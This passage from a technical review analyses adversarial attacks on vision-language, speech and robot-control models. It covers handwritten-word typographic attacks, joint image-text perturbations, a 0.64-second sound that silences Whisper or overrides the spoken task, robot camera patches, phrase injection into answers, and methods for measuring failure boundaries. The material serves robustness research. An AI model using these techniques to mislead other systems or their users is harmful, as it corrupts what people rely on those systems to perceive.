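With two options, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's model scores below that, so the written word actively steers its choice.

The three CommonPool models saw the same number of training examples, which makes the effect of the filter easier to isolate. The filter keeps an image-text pair if OpenAI's CLIP scores the image and caption as similar. CLIP responds strongly to written words, so it probably favours pictures that contain words from their own captions, and a model trained on those pictures then learns to rely on writing too. Westerhoff and colleagues likewise suggest that the filter passes this weakness on to the models trained on its output.

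The size of the squares into which an encoder divides the image also seems to matter. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, with squares 32 pixels wide, scored 60.8% on the handwritten words, compared with 39.7% for ViT-B/16, with squares 16 pixels wide. For the versions trained on LAION-2B, the scores were closer, at 74.7% and 69.2%. Smaller squares probably make letters easier to read. Across the 99 models, the total number of parameters had no clear relationship with robustness.

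A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model is too weak to read. ViT-B/32 models trained on the smallest version of CommonPool scored between 73% and 77% with or without the handwritten word.

### How the language model matters

VLMs that generate text showed a wide range of results on the same photographs:

| Model | Accuracy without a word (%) | With a handwritten word (%) |
|---|---|---|
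| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The largest LLaVA and Gemma models did much better than the smaller ones, but robustness didn't rise steadily with size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 4-billion one, and Llama with 90 billion parameters did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion. The LLaVA versions use language models from different families, so size may not be the only reason the largest one did better.

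All three LLaVA models use the same OpenAI encoder, which reached only 33.9% as a classifier on its own. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA reached 84.9%, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify the object in most cases. A VLM can therefore do well even if its encoder does poorly as a classifier.

In one experiment, a VLM with a more robust encoder was less accurate under attack. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with CLIPA, an encoder that scored 74.8% on its own under the handwritten attack. They expected the VLM to become more robust, but its accuracy under attack was 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. Its accuracy on images without an added word also fell, from 97.2% to 89.7%. They tried only one replacement encoder and didn't tune the training for it. LLaVA also doesn't use the summary vector that CLIP-type models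 use to classify images, so robustness in one may not carry over to the other.

Changing only how the encoder handles text has worked better. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identified the parts of CLIP encoders that carry information about written words and intervened on them without retraining. This substantially raised question-answering accuracy under attack for several VLMs, which is direct evidence that the encoder contributes to the problem.

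### Which words do the damage

A written word adds both a shape and a meaning to the picture. To separate their effects, Lu and colleagues took 600 attacked images from three datasets and altered only the area with the added text. Some alterations kept the word but blurred it, rotated it, shrank it, faded it or changed its font. Others replaced it with a vague word such as "object", with meaningless letters or with partly corrupted text, or removed it altogether. These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B:

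| Image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Without attack text | 88.9 |
| With attack text | 57.1 |
| Attack text with a different appearance | 64.6 |
| Attack text with its meaning changed or removed | 86.6 |

Changing the appearance recovered about 25% of the lost accuracy, while changing or removing the meaning recovered more than 90%. This is unusually strong evidence that the meaning of an edit causes the errors. If extra ink or disturbed pixels were responsible, the new appearance and the meaningless letters should have had similar effects.

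In a further test with 1,810 image-question pairs, Lu and colleagues varied whether the added word was a possible kind of answer and whether it matched the picture. For "What color is the cloth on the drying rack?", the name of a colour is a possible answer, but the name of another visible object is not. Words that couldn't answer the question did little harm, whether or not they matched the picture. Among possible answers, words that didn't match the picture lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points more than words that did.

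The choice of text therefore matters a great deal. SCAM uses unrelated words. In SceneTAP, a program plans both the text and its position so that it looks natural in the scene. In SELF, a VLM writes the misleading text itself to suit the picture. Lu and colleagues tested four VLMs on all three:

| Model | SCAM, handwritten (%) | SceneTAP (%) | SELF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
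| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini looks almost immune on SCAM but gets nearly half of the SELF questions wrong. The datasets contain different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. They can't explain most of it for Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision, which averaged 89% accuracy without attack text on the mixed sample of 600 images. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

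### When the model should read

A model that ignored written words would avoid these errors but fail the many questions that depend on reading. Adding the word "taxi" to a picture of a clock preserves the answer to "What object is this?" but changes the answer to "What does the note say?" *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that combines both kinds of question, about objects and about text, with clean and attacked versions of the pictures. Neither strong VLMs nor existing defences did well on both.

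*Dyslexify* (2025) switches off only 4.5% to 10.1% of a CLIP encoder's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. It selects the heads that carry written words through the encoder. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this raised one encoder's accuracy on SCAM's images with handwritten words from about 70% to 89%. But *Dyslexify* itself warns against using such an encoder for tasks that require reading.

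In some pictures, a person would also trust the writing. If a jar of white powder is labeled "salt", the label is the best evidence of what is inside, so a model that answers "salt" has made no perceptual error, even if someone swapped the labels. A typographic test therefore needs objects that people can identify without the text, like most of those in SCAM.

An encoder that receives the question, or at least an instruction, could in principle process text in an image only when the task requires it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) tested such an encoder on ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong category written in the middle. An instruction to ignore the text made the encoder more robust, and a different instruction made it represent the written word instead of the object.

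## Attacks limited to one modality, one input or a short time span

An attacker often controls only part of what a multimodal model receives. Someone who posts a picture online doesn't know what a user will ask about it, and a noise at the start of a recording leaves the speech after it unchanged. If the attacker can perturb only the first of several inputs, the feasible set is

$$S = S_1 \times \{0\} \times \dots \times \{0\}$$

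where each {0} means that an input stays exactly as it was. The untouched inputs may still contain enough information for the right answer. If a dog appears in 100 frames of a video and an attack spoils ten of them, the model could rely on the other 90. Whether it does so depends on how it combines its inputs.

### Changing the image, the text or both

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) compares all three options on the same model. Its attack, MMAS, adds one fixed pattern to every image and one fixed vector to the vectors of every prompt. The image pattern is a small patch of texture repeated across the picture. The goal is to make the model answer "I am sorry" whatever the image or question.

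They measured success by the cosine similarity between the answer and this target text, so the scores are not shares of images. These are the results for LLaVA on pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3:

| Attack | Classification | Captioning | General questions | Specific questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Image only | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
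| Text only | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On average, the jointly optimised attack raised similarity by 0.45, less than the sum of the two separate gains (0.27 and 0.26). The exception was general questions, where the joint attack added 0.38 even though the image attack alone had no effect and the text attack alone added only 0.07.

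The image attack in the table scored low because it was weak, not because the untouched question protected the model. Fang and colleagues also ran two older attacks that change only the image, and these scored 0.80 and 0.77 on the same general questions. The better of the two averaged 0.82 across the four tasks, so controlling the text as well added about 0.05.

Even this small gain needs independent confirmation. For LLaVA, the reported lead over the better older attack is exactly 0.050 on all four tasks and all three image sets, whereas separate measurements would normally vary.

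The reason for the gain is unclear too. The joint search minimises the usual loss L plus a multiple of

$$R = \|\nabla_{\delta_v} L \cdot \nabla_{\delta_t} L\|_2$$

where δ_v is the image perturbation and δ_t the text perturbation. Fang and colleagues intend R to align the two gradients. But minimising R, as the formula stands, makes their product small, which is the opposite of alignment. The improvement may come simply from searching for both perturbations at the same time.

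The text attack also requires more access than the paper assumes. The paper's attacker can only send queries, but a user can't add an arbitrary vector to a prompt by typing. The text-only results therefore show how sensitive LLaVA is to a shift in its internal vectors, but give little evidence about how it handles rewording. Attackers who must use real words have few to change, since the average VQAv2 question has 6.2 words.

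Fang and colleagues passed adversarial examples computed on LLaVA to commercial models and reported success rates of 38% on GPT-4o, 41% on Gemini 2.0 and 50% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These services accept prompts only as ordinary text, so the prompt was unmodified and the image presumably caused most of the errors. All three models are now old. *MADA-Attack*, a later joint attack, builds on the observation that a VLM's attention to images and text differs from layer to layer.

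When an attack leaves the question unchanged, a model can still answer correctly if the answer doesn't depend on the visual input. In *CAVALRY-V* (2025), an attack on video models, one model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but another example shows a correct description of non-Newtonian fluids despite the perturbation, because the model had learned about such fluids in training. A benchmark with many questions that can be answered from training alone would make a model's perception look more robust than it is.

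### One image among several

Some models compare several images or find the one that matches a description. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks these models by perturbing only some of the images. It uses 17,000 training examples to compute a small set of universal perturbations, usually two, on the model Mantis-CLIP. It then adds them to images for other models, with a budget of 12/255.

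Two of the attack's five loss terms are specific to this setting. One encourages the tokens of untouched inputs to draw on the perturbed images:

$$L_{ctg} = -\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in N} A_{l,h,i,j}$$

Here C contains the clean tokens, N contains the tokens of the perturbed images, and A is the attention from clean token i to perturbed token j in layer l and attention head h. Ishmam and colleagues call this a "contagious" loss. The other term reduces the attention from image tokens to their labels in the prompt, such as "image 1", so that the perturbation works in any position.

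Perturbing two images was clearly more effective than perturbing one, but perturbing more than two added little. Attacks succeeded most often when they perturbed the first two images and slightly less often when they perturbed the last two. Perturbing only the first or only the last image was least effective.

Perturbed images do similar damage in the first and last positions. In these language models, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so perturbed images at the end can't change the vectors of earlier, clean images. They can affect only what follows, such as the question and the answer. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from the model processing the perturbed images directly, and less from their effect on the vectors of clean images.

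The attack's success rate averaged 75.8% across seven models and five test sets, compared with 56.3% for the strongest older attack in each case. The rate is the share of all answers that were wrong, and Ishmam and colleagues don't report how many were wrong without an attack. The lowest average was 59.7% on NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true and guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. If the attack also used two perturbations on this test set, it changed every image here too.

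The study doesn't score answers about the clean images separately, so it can't show how often the error spreads to them. An appendix to *LAMP* (2026) reports a contamination index as indirect evidence. The index multiplies the attention between each pair of clean and perturbed tokens by the cosine distance between their vectors, then averages the products over all pairs. Adding the contagious loss raised the index from 0.14 to 0.31. But the index also rises when a clean token attends more to a perturbed one, even if the clean token's vector still represents its image correctly.

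The effect on answers is also uncertain. According to the appendix, the contagious loss raised attack success on the Mantis-Eval test set from 61.1% to 73.4%, but in the main results success was already 70.3% without that loss. On the set's 217 questions, the loss adds about 27 errors relative to the appendix baseline and about seven relative to the main one. A direct test would perturb two of three images and ask only about the third.

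### A few frames of a video

Video models usually process only a sample of the frames, which limits attackers who don't know which frames will be sampled. Suppose a model samples ten frames from a 300-frame video and the attacker alters 30 at random. On average the sample includes one altered frame, and in about a third of cases it includes none. *VidDoS* (2026) argues that even when altered frames are sampled, combining frames dilutes faint noise before it reaches the language model. The attack in that paper does better with a strong pattern in a small region.

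An attacker can also choose frames by their content. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), which concerns driving, generates captions for the whole video and perturbs the frames that match them best. This is a reasonable way to find frames that matter to the answer, but a frame that matches a caption well may still be redundant. If a red traffic light is visible in 50 frames, perturbing the clearest five leaves 45 that show it.

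Ishmam and colleagues also tested their attack on MVBench, a set of video questions. Across seven models, 80.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 63.1% under the strongest older attack. This suggests that perturbing a few frames can cause errors even when the other frames are clean, although some of the answers would have been wrong without the attack.

An attack can also change only a video's timing and leave its pixels unchanged. *VideoSTF* (2026) starts with videos that produced normal answers and applies temporal transformations, such as reversal. It tries up to 30 altered versions of each video to find ones that make a model repeat itself endlessly. Reversal was the least effective transformation, and almost all the others succeeded within a few queries.

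Part of the reason may be the number of attempts, since a video can be reversed in only one way. If a random transformation has a 10% chance of causing repetition, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 will cause it. The success rate after a single random transformation would therefore better measure how fragile the model is.

### A short stretch of sound

Audio attacks provide the clearest measurements of how a short disturbance affects a long input. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, placed a fixed sound of 0.64 seconds before a recording to stop Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, from transcribing anything. They searched for the sound a that makes the model end its transcript immediately:

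$$\max_a \prod_j P(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x_j), \qquad \|a\|_\infty \le 0.02$$

The symbol ⊕ means that recording x_j follows the added sound, and y_1 is the first thing the model outputs. At 16,000 values per second, the attack controls 10,240 values. The limit of 0.02 keeps the sound quieter than typical speech.

The test recordings come from audiobooks and average 6.2 seconds, so the added sound is about a tenth as long as the speech. With the sound added, eight versions of Whisper produced no transcript for between 97.8% and 99.7% of recordings. A random sound of the same kind had no effect, so the search was responsible for the result.

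The attack leaves the speech itself unchanged, but Whisper can't use it to correct the error. The model produces its transcript one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. The attack needs to change only one token choice, because once Whisper outputs the token that ends the transcript, it stops without using the rest of the recording.

The attack is somewhat less effective on longer speech. On Whisper's medium-sized multilingual model, the recordings it failed to silence completely had 43 words on average, compared with 17 for those it silenced. The transcripts of those longer recordings still shrank to 25 words on average, mostly because words were missing. Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's first output was to each part of the recording. When the attack succeeded, the medium model was about 24 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When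 it failed, the model was more sensitive to the speech.

The same sound worked less often when Raina and colleagues asked the medium model to translate foreign speech into English, silencing only 11% of the French recordings and 51% of the German ones. The language changed along with the task, so the new instruction may explain only part of the drop. Shortening the sound to 0.16 seconds reduced success to nearly zero on every multilingual version.

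Later speech models connect an audio encoder to a general language model. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, repeated the attack on two of them with longer sounds. The table gives the share of recordings that produced no output (%), for two ways of choosing the words:

| Added sound | Qwen2-Audio: greedy / beam | Granite-Speech: greedy / beam |
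|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5 / 95.8 | 74.0 / 17.3 |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 46.0 |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 81.1 |

In greedy search, the model always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts, five in this case, and chooses among them later. This can correct the error in Granite-Speech, because a transcript that continues into the unaltered speech can eventually score higher than one that ends immediately. With 3.2 seconds of added sound, beam search prevented an empty transcript for more than half of the recordings. It didn't help Qwen2-Audio, and many of the Granite transcripts still contained errors.

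The share of silent outputs also doesn't capture smaller failures. A 0.64-second sound never silenced Qwen2-Audio, but it raised the word error rate under greedy search from 6.6% to 22.1%. A 3.2-second sound is half as long as the average recording, so this version of the attack is much less restricted than the original.

Ma and colleagues found that added sound can also override the written instruction, making the model do a different task from the one requested. Leaving the input in another modality unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid the error. In another version of the attack, the sound silences the model only for a particular language or for speakers of one gender, so whether the attack works depends on speech the attacker hasn't changed.

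### Patches in a robot's view

An attacker targeting a vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA may control only a small part of the robot's camera view, but a patch there can stay visible throughout the task. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) used a patch of 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 5% of the picture.

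Their attack needs only the model's encoders. It pushes the image vectors away from their original values and also changes how closely they match the vectors of the instruction. They tested it in LIBERO, a simulated environment with four groups of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times with each of three random seeds. These are the average shares of runs in which the robot failed (%):

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
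|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA with retrained encoder | 26.8 | 27.2 | 65.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

On the original OpenVLA, a random patch causes more than a quarter of the added failures. The second row shows Xu and colleagues' defence, an encoder they retrained to produce nearly the same vectors with and without a patch, updating the patches throughout training. The retraining removed almost all the harm from random patches but only about a third of the failures under the optimised patch. Patches from an older method that directly targets the robot's movements still caused failures in 78% of runs.

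OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view may make these models more robust. But they put a separate patch in each view, so neither view was clean. Patching one camera at a time would show whether the clean view can correct the error. The models also differ in their training, which could explain why π0 did best.

All of the patches, including those from two older methods, contained shapes that resembled a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance, because an arm takes up much of nearly every training picture. If so, a patch that looks like a second arm would mislead the model about where the real one is.

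Patches computed on the publicly available base models were much less effective against the versions trained for LIBERO. For π0, they caused failures in 23.9% of runs, only 4.5 percentage points more than random patches.

### How errors add up over a task

A robot acts many times in a row, so a small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure. If a task has T steps and each has a probability p of a mistake that the robot can't undo, the probability of success is

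$$(1 - p)^T$$

With p = 0.01, the robot succeeds in 61% of tasks with 50 steps but only 13% of tasks with 200 steps.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. If the arm moves to the wrong place, the next camera image may show a situation that rarely occurred in training, and the model may respond badly to that too. If the first mistake spoils every later step and p = 0.001, a task of 100 steps has about five spoiled steps on average and a task of 200 steps has about 19, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of spoiled steps. A robot that notices the mistake and returns to a familiar position avoids most of them.

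The LIBERO results are consistent with such accumulation but don't prove it. One of the four groups, called Long, contains longer tasks, and it had the highest failure rate under attack. Long tasks also fail more often without a patch, so a fair comparison considers only the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If a patch never turns a failure into a success, the optimised patch spoiled these shares of them:

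| Task group | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 39 | 27 |
| Object | 51 | 38 |
| Goal | 80 | 37 |
| Long | 86 | 51 |

Long tasks remain the most vulnerable for both models, but OpenVLA-OFT lost almost as many runs in the Goal group, so task length is not the only factor.

The patch was in view the whole time, so these failures may come from repeated new errors as much as from the consequences of early ones. Showing the patch for only a few steps would distinguish these two causes. The attack on navigating agents that switches the lights at critical moments comes close to this test.

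## Measuring where a model starts to fail

Most of the experiments described so far report how often an attack succeeds at one setting. If a mask with ε = 0.25 fools a model on 87% of images, we still don't know whether ε = 0.05 would have been enough. A researcher can find out by repeating the attack at many settings and recording where failures begin. The result is the vulnerability boundary of one model under one family of attacks.

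### From one success rate to a curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of measuring it at a single value. Let ε*(x) be the smallest budget at which some allowed perturbation makes the model err on image x. The failure curve for n images is then

$$F(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\varepsilon^*(x_i) \le \varepsilon\right]$$

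where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The median minimal budget is the value of ε at which F reaches 50%. Suppose that five images have minimal budgets of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 9, in units of 1/255. The curve rises to 20% at 1, 60% at 2, 80% at 4 and 100% at 9, and the median is 2.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the whole curve by the area under 1 − F, the accuracy curve. If the model was right about every image at the start and the curve continues until accuracy reaches zero, this area equals the average minimal budget, which is 3.6 in the example. If the last image's minimal budget were 30 instead of 9, the average would rise to 7.8 but the median would stay at 2.

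Two models' curves can cross, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget ε, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends binary search as an efficient way to find each image's minimal budget. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, the researcher tries 4/255, and if that fails, 6/255. Eight attacks are enough to search all 255 brightness steps. The paper also advises extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. If it succeeds on fewer than half the images at the largest budget tested, the researcher knows only that the measured median is above that budget.

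The curve also has to start at a low enough budget. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whole-image attacks on Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 with budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255. Answers still resembled the originals at the lower end of that range. A study of these attacks that started at 4/255 would miss most of the boundary. However, an ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so changes of a fraction of a step can measure the model's sensitivity but can't be saved in such a file.

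The horizontal axis can show any restriction that can be ordered, such as line width, the share of pixels changed, maximum rotation or maximum lamp brightness. The researcher varies one restriction and keeps the rest fixed. Each looser limit should allow every attack that the tighter limits allow, as a 20° rotation limit includes all rotations of up to 10°. Shapes such as an X and a circle can't be ordered this way because they cover different pixels, so their results belong in separate curves.

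### Support against amplitude

Varying two restrictions together shows how far one can make up for the other. These invented numbers give the share of initially correct images (%) on which an attack succeeds:

| Share of pixels the attack may change | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 6 | 14 | 46 |
| 1% | 6 | 15 | 30 | 62 |
| 2% | 14 | 31 | 56 | 83 |
| 4% | 30 | 55 | 81 | 95 |

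Reading along a row gives the median amplitude for that support. It lies between 16/255 and 32/255 with 4% of the pixels, between 64/255 and 128/255 with 1%, and above 128/255 with 0.5%. Reporting only the bottom right cell would give a success rate of 95% without locating the boundary.

Under the linear rule, halving the support and doubling the amplitude should leave the success rate unchanged, so the rate should be constant along each diagonal. On the diagonal from 4% at 16/255 to 0.5% at 128/255, it is 30% or 31% in the first three cells but 46% in the last. At that amplitude the model may be far from linear, or the changed pixels may be so conspicuous that they disrupt the model whatever their colours. A control with random colours in the same pixels can distinguish between these explanations.

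### Controls

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random colours in the same mask, at the same amplitude | Any disturbance of these pixels would cause the error |
| Random settings of the same transformation | The model handles such changes badly even without a search |
| The same number of pixels in other shapes | The prescribed shape causes the error |
| Random changes of equal energy across the whole image | The total amount of change causes the error |
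| More search steps and restarts | The remaining images resisted only because the search was weak |

If random colours in the mask succeed on 5% of images and optimised colours on 60%, the search causes most of the errors. Hu and colleagues did not report this comparison for XSPA. For transformations, the random control can change the conclusion, as it did for wrinkles, where random settings seem to cause most of the damage.

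*Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that read scanned documents using bounding boxes around the text. It compared moving the boxes with projected gradient descent (PGD) to moving them at random as a control. In both cases, each moved box had to have an intersection over union of at least 0.6 with the original. Averaged over five random seeds, PGD did more damage than random shifts when the attack combined several kinds of change.

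If the attack tries 100 candidates, a random control should report both the success rate of a single draw and the share of images on which at least one of 100 draws succeeds. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) tested 2,000 random perturbations of each of 300 images on a CLIP classifier. Apparently, about 6.7% of the draws succeeded at 8/255 and 9.4% at 16/255. These successes are probably concentrated on a few fragile images, which only the second measure would show.

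If attacks shaped like a circle, a frame or scattered pixels succeed about as often as attacks shaped like an X, the X shape itself isn't the cause of the model's failures. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to tune the search for each shape separately.

Energy here means the sum of the squared changes. Changing 1% of the pixels by 64/255 has the same energy as changing every pixel by 6.4/255. If random changes of 6.4/255 to every pixel are harmless, energy alone can't explain the errors. Optimised changes to the whole image are a poor control, because under the linear rule they have ten times the effect of optimised changes with the same energy confined to 1% of the pixels.

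### Whether the search was strong enough

If a perturbation of size 6/255 fools the model, the image's minimal budget is at most 6/255, but a better search may find a perturbation of 3/255 that also works. Every measured minimal budget is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and the median across the tested images is an upper bound on their true median.

The bound becomes tighter when a researcher runs several attacks and keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each image. If one attack needs perturbations of size 2 and 8 on two images and another needs 7 and 3, each attack averages 5, but the smallest perturbations for each image average 2.5. *AttackBench* (2024) scores an attack by the area between its curve and the curve built from these smallest perturbations. Even this combined curve can differ from the true one, because it depends on which attacks are in the collection.

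Scionis and colleagues used this approach to divide a fixed amount of computation among attacks, restarts and target classes. On 13 held-out image classifiers, it reached 98.5% to 99.8% of the best possible score under ℓ∞ with 4,000 passes through the model, and 99.1% to 99.9% with 12,000. Most of the improvement available from these attacks therefore came within the first 4,000 passes.

Attacks on VLMs seem to be further from that point. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a small network to produce a starting perturbation from the original picture and a picture of the target. An existing transfer attack, PRAFAttack, then continued from there. They used 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255, and averaged the success rate over six open VLMs:

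| Starting point | Steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 61.6 |
| Random | 600 | 66.8 |
| From the trained network | 50 | 63.4 |
| From the trained network | 300 | 69.0 |
| From the trained network | 600 | 70.2 |

The set of allowed perturbations is the same in every row. The better start also raised average success for a stronger version of the attack on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, from 48.8% to 53.2%. The perturbation budget had a much larger effect than the start. At 8/255, success was only 22.5% with a random start and 25.4% with the better one, so this attack's success rises most steeply between 8/255 and 16/255.

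A practical test is to double the number of steps until the curve stops changing. However, the curve can also stop changing because the search has stalled before finding the best attack. *AdvNav* (2026), an attack on navigating agents, improves a group of noise patterns over several rounds. When the group was small, extra rounds helped little because the patterns were too similar. Another warning sign is a curve that flattens early or falls as the budget grows, which is hardness inversion again. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026), which studies attacks that lengthen a model's answers, found no consistent gain above a budget of 8/255.

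### An apparent threshold at 4/255

Attacks that try to make a VLM see a different picture have had limited success at budgets of 4/255 or less. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) ask whether the models are robust at these budgets or the attacks are weak.

Zhang and colleagues paired 469 COCO photographs with photographs of other objects, such as a dog with a cat, and gave the attack full access to Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL passes a picture to its language model as four sequences of vectors, one at the input and three that it adds in early layers. Each position in a sequence corresponds to a fixed part of the picture. The attack raises the cosine similarity between every vector of the dog picture and the vector at the same position in the cat picture, so it adds the cat and removes the dog at the same time. For comparison, they ran an ordinary PGD attack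 that raises the probability of the answer "cat" to one question.

They asked the model to name the main object, and asked in separate conversations whether there was a cat and whether there was a dog. Strict success required the answers "cat", "yes" and "no". The table gives the results of the vector attack, including a repetition on Qwen2.5-VL:

| ε | Qwen3-VL: strict success (%) | Qwen3-VL: confirms the target (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: strict success (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms the target (%) |
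|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 6.8 | 38.8 |
| 4/255 | 38.2 | 80.6 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| 8/255 | 64.4 | 98.3 | 66.1 | 96.4 |

At 16/255, strict success on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. The ordinary attack stayed at about 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, so a researcher using only that attack would have put the median budget above 16/255. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a median budget of about 5.5/255.

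Even that estimate turned out to be too high. In a further test at 4/255, Zhang and colleagues changed only which vectors the attack compares:

| Vectors the attack compares | Strict success at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|
| Input sequence only | 12.6 |
| All four sequences (the main attack) | 38.2 |
| All four, at an earlier stage of the model | 47.1 |
| The three later sequences only | 50.1 |

Leaving out the input sequence raises the success rate to half of the pairs, which lowers the median budget to about 4/255. The estimate has fallen from above 16/255 to about 4/255 with the same model, pictures and allowed perturbations. It could fall further, because each search ran only once, for 500 steps from the original picture, and Zhang and colleagues kept the last perturbation rather than the best one. They also don't report a combined result that uses the most successful attack for each pair.

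They conclude that the 4/255 threshold comes from existing methods and not from the models. The evidence supports this for the two Qwen models under white-box access. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack did not converge within 500 steps, so that model's boundary is unknown. The ordinary attack may also have plateaued partly because it stopped as soon as "cat" became the most probable answer to its one question, so it would not have used a larger budget to change the answers to the other questions.

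The low budgets apply when the image reaches the model exactly as the attacker saved it. Zhang and colleagues did not require the perturbations to survive compression or to work on other models. An attacker who needs either will usually need a larger budget, as the transfer attack's 22.5% success rate at 8/255 suggests.

The same method achieved strict success on 35.9% of 128 pairs of short videos at a budget of 1/255, at which it almost never succeeded on photographs. The number of frames doesn't seem to explain the difference, since sampling between 4 and 20 frames changed strict success at 2/255 by less than eight points. The videos and photographs come from different collections, so the material may be part of the reason.

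### What counts as a failure

The boundary also depends on what the researcher counts as a failure. If Qwen3-VL only has to confirm that there is a cat, the median budget in the table is about 2.5/255 instead of 5.5/255. For 42.4% of the pairs at 4/255, the model confirmed the target but still named or confirmed the original object. One description combined the target's cat with the stone steps from the original picture.

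An attack can also remove the original content without inserting the target. Zhang and colleagues adapted an older encoder attack to aim at a target picture. At 16/255, it made Qwen3-VL deny that the original object was present in 31% of the photographs but name the target in fewer than 1%.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, score the two effects separately. They tried to make four small open VLMs include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in answers to ordinary questions about a picture. Their 6,615 pairs of answers, before and after the attack, come from seven pictures and seven phrases at ε = 16/255:

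| What counts as success | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| A text comparison finds noticeably different wording | 66.4 |
| A language model judges the answer substantially or completely different | 46.6 |
| The answer contains anything related to the phrase | 0.76 |
| The answer contains the phrase almost word for word | 0.03 |

Insertion occurred in 50 pairs by the broadest definition, and word for word in two. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing from a reported 66% success rate about whether an attacker can choose the answer. The low insertion rate isn't a general limit, since Zhang and colleagues, who computed each perturbation for one pair of pictures, inserted a chosen object far more often at the same budget. Liu and Lao's method builds a perturbation that has to work for many questions and passes it through a second network, which loses much of the phrase.

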